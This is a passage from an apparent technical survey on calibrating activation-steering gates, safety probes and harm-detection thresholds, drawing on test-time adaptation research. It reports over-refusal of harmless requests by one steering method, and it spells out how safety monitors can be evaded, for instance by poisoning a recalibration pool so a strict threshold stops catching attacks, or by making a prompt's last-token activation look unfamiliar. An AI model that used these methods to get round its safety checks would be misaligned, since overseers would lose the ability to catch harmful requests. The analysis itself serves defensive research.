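CAST refused more than a fifth of the harmless neighbours on both models, but an operator who tracked only MMLU would miss this because the scores barely changed. Canesse and colleagues had tuned every method on validation data, so stale calibration does not explain these refusals. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who asks about poisons could be refused on the first day of deployment.

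### Three responses to an unfamiliar input

The operator has to choose what happens when a gate flags an input as unfamiliar. The support gate switches steering off. This works well on maths problems, where steering towards truthful answers does harm and the unsteered model is fine. But Dalili and colleagues tested this only on ordinary questions. For a safety intervention, unfamiliar inputs also include attacks in Zulu or Base64, and switching steering off removes the protection against them. Because the gate reads only the last token of the prompt, an attacker may only need to make that token's activation look unusual.

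A rule that keeps full strength steers unfamiliar inputs as usual, so an input can't escape steering just by being unfamiliar. But this can destroy much of the model's ability, as ungated COBRAS shows. It also doesn't guarantee protection. On one Llama model, a steering direction taken from another language removed few of the unsafe tool calls that Hindi prompts produced.

Lee and colleagues made a stricter variant of CAST by flipping its comparison, so that the model refuses everything outside one known category. The model also refused categories absent from training, such as gambling and malware. The method worked better for a distinctive category such as hate speech than for legal opinions, which overlap more with other topics. It could suit an assistant that answers only health questions, but a public chatbot using it would refuse too many requests.

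Escalation sends the input to a more capable check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe runs throughout the answer and calls a classifier that needs more computing power, depending on the probe's confidence. This system used less computing power and resisted attacks better than an earlier two-stage system. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier were also less correlated than scores from two such classifiers, so a second stage can add information that the probe lacks.

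Kramár and colleagues describe such cascades as reserving the compute-heavy stage for ambiguous inputs. But a probe can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar input, and a system that escalates only middling scores would not escalate such cases. It therefore needs a measure of unfamiliarity, such as u(x), as a second trigger.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20,000 of a service's weekly prompts are unfamiliar and 200 of those are attacks. The ordinary harmfulness gate opens for half of the attacks and a fifth of the harmless prompts, and steering then always produces a refusal. A second classifier would block 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless prompts.

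| Response to unfamiliar prompts | Attacks stopped, of 200 | Harmless prompts refused, of 19,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch steering off | 0 | 0 |
| Keep full strength | 100 | 3,960 |
| Refuse all of them | 200 | 19,800 |
| Send all to a second classifier | 180 | 396 |

Escalation does best here because the example assumes that the second classifier works well on unfamiliar inputs. An operator has to test that assumption, since the second classifier's training data may have the same gaps as the first's. Human review is far more expensive because, at one minute per prompt, 20,000 prompts would occupy about eight people full time. Users would also have to wait for their answers.

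The right default depends on the harm the intervention is meant to prevent. If it only makes answers somewhat more truthful, switching it off is reasonable, because the user still gets the ordinary model. If it guards against help with weapons or cyberattacks, it is better to escalate to the second stage by default, and to apply the intervention at full strength when that stage is unavailable.

### No shared state between users

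All of these rules use the current user's activations and a set of stored numbers. CAST and the support gate compute one decision per answer, while DSAS and GAPS compute a new one at every token. User inputs don't change the stored numbers, so one user's inputs cannot weaken another user's protection, which can happen when a system updates a shared threshold from live traffic.

Fixed rules are also easier to test. The same prompt in the same context always gets the same gate value, apart from small numerical differences, so a test result stays valid until the operator changes the model or the rule.

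A small change to the code can remove this separation. The support gate ranks each prompt against stored scores from TruthfulQA. If an engineer replaced those scores with scores from the latest 817 live prompts, the formula would stay the same, but one user's prompts could change the steering for everyone else.

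## What batch normalization shows about recomputing statistics

*Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced batch normalization, a component meant to speed up the training of neural networks. Image-recognition researchers have run large-scale tests of models that replace the component's stored statistics with ones computed from live inputs. They found large gains in some conditions and severe losses in others.

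An image network divides its activations into channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one feature, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each place in the image. Batch normalization rescales every number x in a channel:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned weights. During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch, the group of images it processes together. It also keeps running averages of both, and after training it normally uses those averages for every image. A standard image network therefore runs on frozen statistics, and its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

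Fog or poor lighting shifts the values in a channel, so the old mean and variance no longer centre and scale them properly. Later layers then receive numbers outside the range they received in training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) and *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) test computing μ and σ² from the incoming images instead. The method needs no labels and does not change the weights.

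### Gains on damaged images

Schneider and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, to 50,000 photographs. Recomputing the batch normalization statistics raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 39.2% to 50.7%.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two collections of small, severely damaged images with 10 and 100 classes respectively.

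| Images | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, average of 15 kinds of damage | 57.5% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, low contrast | 33.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C, JPEG compression | 73.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C, average of 15 kinds of damage | 33.0% | 53.3% |

Low contrast shrinks the spread of values across the whole image, which is close to the kind of change that a new mean and variance can undo. JPEG compression discards detail that rescaling can't restore.

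Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch from each damaged set, reused them for all later batches, and kept nearly all of the improvement. The gain came from statistics that fitted the new conditions, so an operator could collect one sample, check it and freeze the result.

If conditions have not changed, recomputing the statistics only adds noise. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the originals, recomputing lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. It also helps little when different shifts are mixed, because one mean cannot correct for fog and image noise at once. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the kinds of damage into one stream, recomputing lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. In a similar mixture, Nado and colleagues still found that the network's confidence matched its accuracy better with recomputed statistics than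 with stored ones.

### A batch that holds only one class

A batch mean depends on which objects are in the images as well as how the images look. For example, a feature might average +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The training data contained equal numbers of both, so the stored mean is 0. The network subtracts the mean from the feature and classifies the image as a cat if the result is positive.

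| Batch | Batch mean | Errors with the stored mean | Errors with the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cats, half dogs | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Half and half, lighting raises every value by 1 | 1 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 90% cats, normal lighting | 0.8 | 2.3% | 31% |
| Only cats, normal lighting | 1 | 2.3% | 50% |

In the last row, subtracting the batch mean moves the average cat from +1 to 0, the decision boundary. A batch of only dogs would also be centred on 0, so the feature no longer distinguishes the two animals.

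The batch with changed lighting and the all-cat batch both have a mean of 1, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. Subtracting it corrects the first batch but damages the second. The variance can help distinguish them in this example, because a batch of one class is less spread out. But low contrast also reduces the spread, so a small variance isn't enough to show that a batch lacks variety.

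Zhang and colleagues produced this failure with real images. They used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a network trained only on the photographs. They recomputed the statistics for each batch of 64 images and averaged the network's predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the four styles arrived one after another or mixed together. When the images arrived grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. Mirroring treats each image separately, so the order of arrival can only have lowered accuracy through the recomputed statistics.

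A small number of labels can prevent most of this loss. PORTAL, a controller built by Zhang and colleagues, uses labels for a few images from each batch to choose between the unchanged model and several adapted versions. It reached 51.3% accuracy on the class-grouped images. On CIFAR-10-C, where recomputing nearly always helps, it came within 0.4 points of the best fixed rule. It used about 612 labels there, while a simpler selection method used 7,065 for similar accuracy.

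The labelled inputs have to represent the rest of the traffic. In a simplified model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, extra labels do harm when the choice of inputs is biased enough. For example, if one rule is 5 points more accurate but the labelled sample understates its advantage by 8 points, the controller picks the worse rule 62% of the time after 25 labels and 88% after 400, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 per label. An operator could introduce this kind of bias by labelling only prompts that already score high.

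### Mixing stored and new statistics

The simplest compromise moves only part of the way towards the new statistics. You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, call their version α-BN:

μ = α · μ_stored + (1 − α) · μ_batch

They mix the standard deviations in the same way and set α to 0.9 for image classification. In the cat-and-dog example, this reduces errors on the all-cat batch from 50% to 3.6%. But a fixed α also limits the benefit of recomputing when the lighting changes, where errors fall only from 25% with the stored mean to 21%.

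That trade-off suits settings where fully replacing the statistics does more harm than good. Fuming You and colleagues found this in datasets whose images differ in style or source rather than in damage. Full replacement lowered average accuracy from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS, from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS and from 66.5% to 63.9% on Office-Home. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between the new statistics and weights learned with the old ones.

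Schneider and colleagues let the mixture depend on the number of new images, n:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_batch

The constant N is the number of images that the stored mean counts for. With N = 16, one new image leaves 94% of the weight on the stored mean, while 1,000 new images leave less than 2%. This rule protects against noisy estimates from small samples but not against large, unrepresentative samples, because 1,000 pictures of cats get the same weight as 1,000 varied pictures.

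*TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate mixing weight for each channel before deployment. It measures which channels react most to artificially altered training images and starts those channels with more weight on the new statistics. Further training on labelled images then adjusts the weights before they are frozen. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10-C.

| Images per batch | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics | TTN |
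|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.3% | 14.5% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 90.0% | 18.0% |

With one image per batch, recomputed statistics are no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, while TTN is about as accurate as stored statistics. On CIFAR-100-C, however, TTN's error rate with one image per batch was 57.7%, compared with 46.8% for stored statistics.

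An operator could borrow the idea by translating or lengthening harmless calibration prompts and checking which of a probe's stored numbers shift. The safest numbers to update would be those that shift under harmless changes but not under harmful ones. This prepares the system only for changes the operator thought to simulate.

### Smoothing over time

If the classes balance out in the long run, averaging over many batches can remove the distortion from any one of them. Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, keep a moving average:

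μ_t = α · μ_(t−1) + (1 − α) · μ_batch

On CIFAR-100-C, the network was 53.5% accurate with stored statistics. Recomputing them for each batch raised accuracy to 64.3% when images arrived in random order, but lowered it to 27.3% when images of the same class tended to arrive together. With the moving average, accuracy was 64.8% in the first case and 63.5% in the second.

The recovery depends on how long an imbalance lasts. With α = 0.95, the old value loses half its weight after about 14 batches. Five all-cat batches in a row therefore move the mean only part of the way toward the cat mean, but a hundred move it almost all the way. The long-run average was a good estimate because the classes in the grouped stream were balanced overall. It may be a poor estimate for a chat service whose share of harmful prompts rises for months.

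*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) balances the sample directly. It keeps 64 images in memory, with similar numbers from each predicted class, and updates the statistics from them. It also compares each image's mean and variance with the stored values and corrects only differences too large to be explained by chance. On CIFAR-10-C, its error rate was 21.1% when images of the same class arrived together and 17.6% when images arrived in random order.

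Balancing by prediction works only if the predictions are accurate enough. A safety probe that misclassifies a new kind of attack as harmless text would store the attacks as harmless examples and then adjust its statistics to fit them. The images in these experiments also came from classes the network had been trained on.

### Matching the whole distribution

A mean and a variance cannot describe a distribution with two peaks or a long tail. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) match percentiles instead. They store each channel's percentiles on the training data and compute the same percentiles for the new batch. They then replace each new value with the training value at the same percentile, so a value at the 80th percentile of the new batch becomes the 80th percentile of the training data.

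This can undo any distortion that preserves the order of values, including ones that stretch high values more than low ones. On moderately damaged ImageNet-C images, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalization from 41.6% to 54.4%, slightly above the 53.1% from recomputing the mean and variance.

Percentile matching is no safer when a batch holds only one class. In the cat-and-dog example, it would spread the all-cat batch over both peaks of the training distribution. Half the cats would land among the dogs, mostly far from the decision boundary, so most of the errors would have high confidence. A threshold that always flags the top 1% of recent prompts has the same weakness, because it flags the same share of prompts whatever they contain.

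The extreme percentiles are also the hardest to estimate. Mehrbod and colleagues found that the minimum in batches of 128 was consistently too high and the maximum too low, compared with a reference set of 10,000. They partly solved this by averaging the extremes of many small samples. Alarm thresholds usually sit in the upper tail, so an operator needs far more data to update one than to update a mean.

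### How far the analogy reaches

Transformer language models normally use layer normalization or a close variant instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance from a single token's activation, so one user's text doesn't affect the normalization of another's. The model stores no average over past inputs, so it has no batch statistics to update when traffic shifts from English to Swahili.

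A safety intervention stores its own numbers, such as a probe's means and standard deviations, a steering vector's σ, or a threshold or cap. Recomputing them changes how the intervention reads or moves an activation, but it doesn't repair the processing that produced the activation. Image networks gained so much from recomputing batch normalization statistics because those statistics are part of that processing.

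In one experiment, Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics of only the last batch normalization layer and left the earlier ones frozen. The network did worse than when every layer used its stored statistics, because correcting one layer could not make up for the shifts that had built up in the earlier layers. Most safety interventions also work at only one layer or a few.

Large-scale training reduces the benefit further. Recomputing statistics improved a network trained only on ImageNet by about 10 points on Schneider and colleagues' error measure. The same architecture improved by only 0.1 points after training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and recomputing made a larger version 1.6 points worse. Language models have also been trained on very large and varied data, but an intervention's statistics often come from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so they may fit new traffic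 badly even when the model performs well on it.

The percentile method gives a more direct comparison because it works with any kind of normalization. It added 12.8 points to the ResNet-50 with batch normalization, but only 3.8 and 3.0 points to two image transformers.

The design of image benchmarks also favours adaptation. Corruptions such as fog leave every label intact, and the classes are usually balanced. Xiao and Snoek (2024) note in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, that the large majority of methods address this kind of covariate shift. For a safety intervention, however, the change in activations may itself be the harmful behaviour.

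Statistics recomputed for a safety intervention depend on what the batch contains, just as they do in batch normalization. In the earlier made-up traffic, the threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful prompts. Suppose the system stores that threshold as a distance from the mean in standard deviations, and harmful prompts again rise from 1% of traffic to 10%. The mean moves from 0.03 to 0.30 and the standard deviation from 1.04 to 1.35. Recomputing both raises the threshold to 3.27, and detection falls to about 40%. An attacker can cause this drop without knowing the statistics, but one who knew them could choose inputs to make it worse.

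### Learning a correction in a frozen network

*SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026) comes closer to activation steering. It leaves a vision model's weights frozen and inserts small modules between groups of layers. Each module multiplies every channel by a scale γ and adds a shift β. It starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, which changes nothing, and then learns both from unlabelled images.

With no labels to learn from, SPeaR minimises a sum of three terms:

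- An uncertainty term favours confident predictions. It switches off once average uncertainty falls below a set level, and the system skips batches that are already below it.
- A diversity term pushes the average prediction over the batch towards equal shares for all classes, so that the model doesn't assign everything to one class.
- An anchor term penalises movement away from γ = 1 and β = 0, more heavily in later layers, where a small change affects the answer more.

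On severely damaged ImageNet-C images, SPeaR cut the error rate of an image transformer from 48.4% to 31.1% with batches of 16, and to 36.2% with batches of 4. It learned at most about 4,600 parameters in a model with 86 million. The transformer had no batch statistics to recompute, so the improvement came from the learned scales and shifts. Transformers can therefore improve substantially, at least on damaged images.

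The diversity term would be a poor fit for a harm detector. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a correct detector assigns about 1% of them to the harmful class, but the term is lowest when the detector assigns half. An operator could replace the equal shares with the expected ones, but cannot determine the share of harmful prompts from unlabelled traffic.

The uncertainty term has a different weakness. If a detector confidently scores a new attack as harmless, its uncertainty is already low, so the system would skip the batch and leave the mistake in place. Dip and Etemad had good reason to skip such batches, since they found that training further on confident predictions reinforces errors. They tested image classification, where the aim is to restore the accuracy the network had on clean images. They also updated the modules continuously, which risks collapse over long runs.

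### Recentring probes on new data

A probe that standardises its inputs computes

score = Σ wᵢ · (hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + b

where hᵢ is the i-th number in the activation, wᵢ is its weight, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its stored mean and standard deviation. Recentring replaces every μᵢ with the mean on new data. For a linear probe like this one, that adds the same constant to every score. The ranking of prompts stays the same and so does the AUROC. If the operator also resets the threshold to the same percentile, the probe flags exactly the same prompts as it would have with the old means and a reset threshold.

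Recentring a linear probe on one pool of data therefore has the same effect as moving its threshold, and the same limits. Re-estimating σᵢ can change the ranking of inputs because it alters the relative weight of each number. Using a different mean for each group of inputs can also change the ranking.

Recomputing the standard deviations may weaken the features that respond to attacks. If attacks make one number in the activation vary more, its σᵢ grows and its influence on the score shrinks. A feature distributed like the scores in the example, which cluster around 0 and 3, would lose 22% of its weight as attacks rose from 1% to 10% of traffic.

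Computing a separate mean for each group helps if the groups differ in style but have the same composition. *READER* (2026), which identifies language models from their answers, compared the signatures of 100 models in two subject areas. Subtracting each area's mean raised the share of models correctly matched across the areas from 9% to 25%. The same 100 models appeared in both areas, so the subtraction removed what the signatures in each area had in common without removing the differences between models. Groups in live traffic rarely have the same composition, and one language or topic may attract more harmful requests than another.

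The system also has to assign each input to a group. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a small change to an image near the boundary between two clusters can completely change its correction. Instead of assigning each image to a single cluster, the paper's method fits a mixture model to the unlabelled images, uses it to estimate what is specific to each image's domain, and subtracts that estimate. It had the best average accuracy of the methods compared on ten collections. For a safety probe, a smoother correction would reduce sudden jumps between languages, but it would still remove the signal if the clusters separated harmful from harmless requests.

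This risk also applies to language models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that activations for hallucinated and correct answers differ mainly in their averages. Removing the direction between the two averages reduced detection to chance. If a group contained only hallucinated answers, its mean would include that difference, and recentring the group would subtract it, as with the batch of cats.

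Frozen statistics can also keep working when the model changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied them, with their means and standard deviations unchanged, to two successors of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. AUROC doesn't measure whether the old thresholds still fit.

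Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, recentred activations to move probes between six models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, centred each model's activations on its own mean for those sentences, and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets. Applying the rotation to a probe from one model produced a probe for the other without any labels. For three tasks that depend only on the prompt, including XSTest, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the new model. For sycophancy, which depends on how each model behaves, the moved probes had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for probes trained on the new model.

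Alpman and Altun also tried whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and several flexible maps. These matched the neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did but produced less accurate probes. The maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the direction the probe relied on. An operator who judged a recalibration by how closely the new activations matched the old ones would have chosen the wrong method.

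Whether the matching works can also depend on the text used for it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) matched activations on movie reviews in an experiment on two Qwen models. It reports that a sentiment probe then transferred but safety probes did not, and it recommends using unlabelled text from the deployment domain. Alpman and Altun got good results with neutral sentences, possibly because a rotation cannot shrink a direction that the sentences barely activate. Text from the target domain still improved their results by about 0.02 AUROC.

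As with the jailbreak detectors, a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt did not work well on another. Alpman and Altun set the probe's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, but the probe then flagged too many of the safe prompts in XSTest.

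## How each choice can be manipulated

When a system recalibrates on live traffic, everyone who sends it a prompt, including attackers, supplies part of its calibration data. The statistic being stored determines how far a few inputs can move its value.

### What contamination does to each statistic

If clean calibration values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a share ε of the pool is contaminated with values k standard deviations from the clean mean, the mean moves by ε · k. One value 100 standard deviations away therefore moves the mean of 1,000 values by 0.1. The same value raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3, because the standard deviation depends on squared distances.

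In the running example, that error lengthens the steering push from 4 units to about 13, which could easily make answers incoherent. In a probe that standardises its inputs, the same error cuts the affected input's influence on the score by 70%. Shrinking a standard deviation is much harder. Contaminated values shrink σ most when they sit exactly at the mean, and even then they must make up 75% of the pool to halve it. An attacker can therefore use a recalibrated σ to spoil answers far more easily than to weaken the steering.

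A median depends on which side of it each value lies, not on how far away the value is. If a fraction ε of the pool is contaminated and all the contaminated values lie on one side, the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the clean data. This shifts it by 0.07 standard deviations at 5% contamination and 0.97 at 40%. Contaminated values can move the median without limit only when they make up at least half the pool. The median-based σ that Bonás and colleagues used has the same protection.

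Percentiles, which set most thresholds and caps, are less robust the closer they lie to the tail. Suppose an operator places a threshold so that a share α of the pool exceeds it, and a share d of the contaminated inputs lies above that point. If f is the share of harmless inputs above it, then

α = (1 − ε) · f + ε · d

and therefore

f = (α − ε · d) / (1 − ε)

f falls to (α − ε)/(1 − ε) when the contaminated inputs all score very high (d = 1), and rises to α/(1 − ε) when they all score very low (d = 0). The table applies these formulas to a 1% threshold and the made-up bell curves in which harmless prompts score around 0 and attacks around 3.

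| Contamination of the pool | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| 0.5% very high scores | 0.5% | 66% |
| 0.9% very high scores | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1% very high scores | No longer limited by harmless data | Possibly none |
| 1% very low scores | 1.01% | 75% |
| 10% very low scores | 1.1% | 76% |
| 50% very low scores | 2% | 83% |

With a strict threshold, an attacker must control half the pool to double the false alarms but only 1% of it to switch detection off. Strict thresholds are therefore easiest to manipulate into missing harm. A 5% threshold is less vulnerable, since making 1% of the pool very high scores lowers the false-positive rate only to 4%. A cap at the 25th percentile is harder still to manipulate, because 1% contamination moves it by about 0.02 standard deviations and an attacker needs a quarter of the pool to remove its limit.

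The size of the pool determines how many prompts that share amounts to. A service with a million prompts a week receives 1,000 in about ten minutes. If its threshold is computed from the latest 1,000 scores, an attacker can disable it with ten prompts in ten minutes, but would need 10,000 if it were computed from the whole week's scores. Splitting traffic into groups also makes the pools smaller. If a language accounts for 1,000 prompts a week and has its own 1% threshold, an attacker needs only ten prompts in that language, however large the service is.

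### Contamination without an attacker

The formula also applies when nobody is trying to move the threshold. If an operator calibrates on unlabelled traffic and 1% of it is ordinary attacks, the 1% threshold in the bell-curve example is 2.67 instead of 2.33, and detection falls from 75% to 63%. The false-positive rate also falls, from 1% to 0.4%, so an operator who monitors only false positives would think the change was an improvement.

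Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound of the same form for detectors whose calibration data contain unnoticed outliers. On nine datasets, they found contamination made the detectors flag fewer ordinary inputs than intended and usually miss more outliers. They note that the effect reverses if the outliers score lower than ordinary inputs, but consider this less common when the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody is choosing the outliers to manipulate it.

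One remedy is to delete the highest scores before calibrating, but this also removes harmless prompts that scored high. In the example, deleting the top 1% of the pool and then setting a 1% threshold on the rest flags 1.2% of harmless prompts. The error grows if a system repeatedly recalibrates only on prompts that its current threshold let through. Each update removes the top of the distribution, and after ten updates a 1% threshold flags about 10% of unchanged traffic.

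Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the highest-scoring items and remove only the true outliers. This takes little work. In the bell-curve example, with ten attacks in a pool of 1,000 prompts, a reviewer who labels the top 50 finds about nine of the attacks. Reviewing only high scores works here because low-scoring attacks, like the tenth, barely change a threshold set for false positives. It is a poor way to measure how many attacks a probe misses.

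### How fast an attacker can drag an average

Security researchers studied this problem long before language models. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that averages past inputs into a centre and flags any new input farther than r from that centre. The detector updates the centre as it runs, so an attacker can try to move the centre until the detector accepts an input it would have flagged at the start.

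Because the detector learns only from inputs that it accepts, each one can move the centre by only a small step. If the detector starts with n inputs and then receives i inputs, all from the attacker, the centre moves at most

- ln(1 + i/n) radii if the detector keeps every input it has accepted
- i/n radii if it gives new inputs a fixed weight of 1/n

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 inputs if the detector keeps everything and 3,000 if it doesn't. However, the detector is updated to follow harmless changes in traffic, and keeping everything makes it slower and slower to do so.

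Real attackers share the traffic with other users, whose inputs keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker controls a share ν of the inputs and the detector uses the fixed weight, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν) radii

however long the attack lasts. At 5% of traffic the limit is 0.053 radii, and at 50% it is one full radius.

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary, so an attacker would have needed to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

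The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept harmless inputs. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject them, and the attacker's share of accepted inputs grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops updates and restores a safe state when the false-positive rate passes a set level. When that level is 0.5% and the attacker supplies 5% of traffic, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

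An operator could protect a probe's stored means in the same way, by updating them only from activations near the current means. This works less well for a strict threshold. The inputs that determine a top-1% threshold are extreme by definition, so filtering out extreme inputs produces the same creeping error as recalibrating on unflagged prompts.

### Image networks that share statistics between users

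Kloft and Laskov's attacker needs many inputs because the detector averages over a long history. Image networks that recompute their batch normalization statistics average over a single batch, so a few inputs have far more weight.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious images in a batch can change the network's predictions for other people's images. In each batch of 200, a simulated attacker tried to make the network give a chosen wrong label to someone else's image without altering that image. On ImageNet-C, this worked 80.8% of the time when 2.5% of the batch was malicious and 99.5% of the time at 5%. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack. The attack worked 25.9% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious, 55.5% at 10% and 92.8% at 20%.

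The attacker could also target the predictions on all the other images at once. When 10% of the images were malicious, the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 48% to 79%. However, Wu and colleagues gave their attacker strong advantages, including access to the network's weights and the other images in the batch.

A network with frozen statistics is immune to this attack. Wu and colleagues tried a compromise that gave the stored statistics 60% of the weight and used only stored statistics in the last few layers. On ImageNet-C with 10% malicious images, this cut the attack's success by about half with almost no loss of accuracy. However, they warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

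*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. The paper proves that one malicious value can move a mean by any amount, while a malicious minority can move a median only within the range of the harmless values. The method still computes the variance as an ordinary average of squared distances from the median, because using a median there as well reduced accuracy too much. The table shows how often the targeted attack succeeded on CIFAR-10-C.

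| Malicious share of the batch | Batch mean | Batch median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 99.5% | 38.3% |

On ImageNet-C with 10% malicious images, the median lowered the attack's success rate from 97.8% to 0.4%. Without an attack, the median raised the error rate from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C and from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C. When the attacker contaminated only one batch, a moving average over batches, with no median, lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C to 11.0%.

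Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier tests overstated the danger because a real attacker cannot see other users' images or the network's current weights. Without this access, they attacked seven methods, most of which update some of the network's weights as well as its statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, error rates rose by less than 5 points for the two most robust methods and from 20% to 74% for the simplest.

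The frozen network had an error rate of 44% on the same images, so the simplest adaptation method did better than freezing until it was attacked, and much worse afterwards. Su and colleagues then added safeguards, so that the system ignored uncertain predictions, compared each prediction with those for altered copies of the image, and updated through a moving average. Under attack, the error rate returned to about 20%, less than half that of the frozen network. The images were badly damaged, so freezing did worse here than it usually would.

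Both defences were less effective in a later test. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, also denied their attacker access to other users' images and to the updated weights. Their attack changed the predictions only for images that carried a particular mark, and it still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. They explain that inputs designed to shift means can shift medians too. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' proof, which shows that the median can move only so far, but not that a shift within that limit is harmless. Using a moving average of the network's weights reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a modified attack succeeded about 41% of the time.

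Screening out suspicious inputs did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues found that filters based on uncertainty reduced the share of malicious images in a batch from 20% to 15% at best. In Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments, the network's predictions were less uncertain for malicious images than for ordinary ones. The attack also left the overall mix of predicted classes almost unchanged, so an operator who monitored only that mix would probably have missed it. Researchers are still proposing defences, such as the add-on for existing adaptation methods in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

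These success rates probably overstate the risk for a safety intervention that recalibrates only a few numbers. An image network recomputes statistics at many layers, and a small shift at one layer affects all the later ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that having more of these layers makes a network easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on a network with 28 batch normalization layers and 79% on one with 16. But malicious inputs making up 1% of the pool can disable a strict threshold directly, without shifts building up across layers.

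Language models that update their weights during use are also at risk. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that learning from conversations raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 13 percentage points.

### Whether recalibration protects against practised attacks

Freezing rules out contamination after launch, but attackers can study a fixed public rule at leisure and reuse whatever gets past it.

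Recalibrating a threshold does little about that, because every prompt keeps its score. In the bell-curve example, an attack worded to score 0 has the same score as the average harmless prompt and passes at any threshold an operator could tolerate. Moving the threshold from 2.33 to 2.5 changes the outcome only for prompts that score between those values, which include about 6% of attacks. Changing the steering scale or cap likewise leaves the direction unchanged. Retraining the probe changes the scores and may block attacks that worked before, but attackers can then study the new version.

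Frequent updates might still help by hiding the current values. Su and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test, because they compared attackers with different knowledge of a network that kept changing. Against the simplest adaptation method on CIFAR-10-C, one type of attack raised the error rate to 38% when the attacker knew only the original network, 54% when the attacker kept a copy up to date by watching the service's answers, and 57% when the attacker had full access to the current network. Updating therefore hindered attackers who relied on old information but did little to hinder those who kept observing the service. A chat service that returns only text reveals less than an image classifier that returns probabilities, so its probe would be harder to copy.

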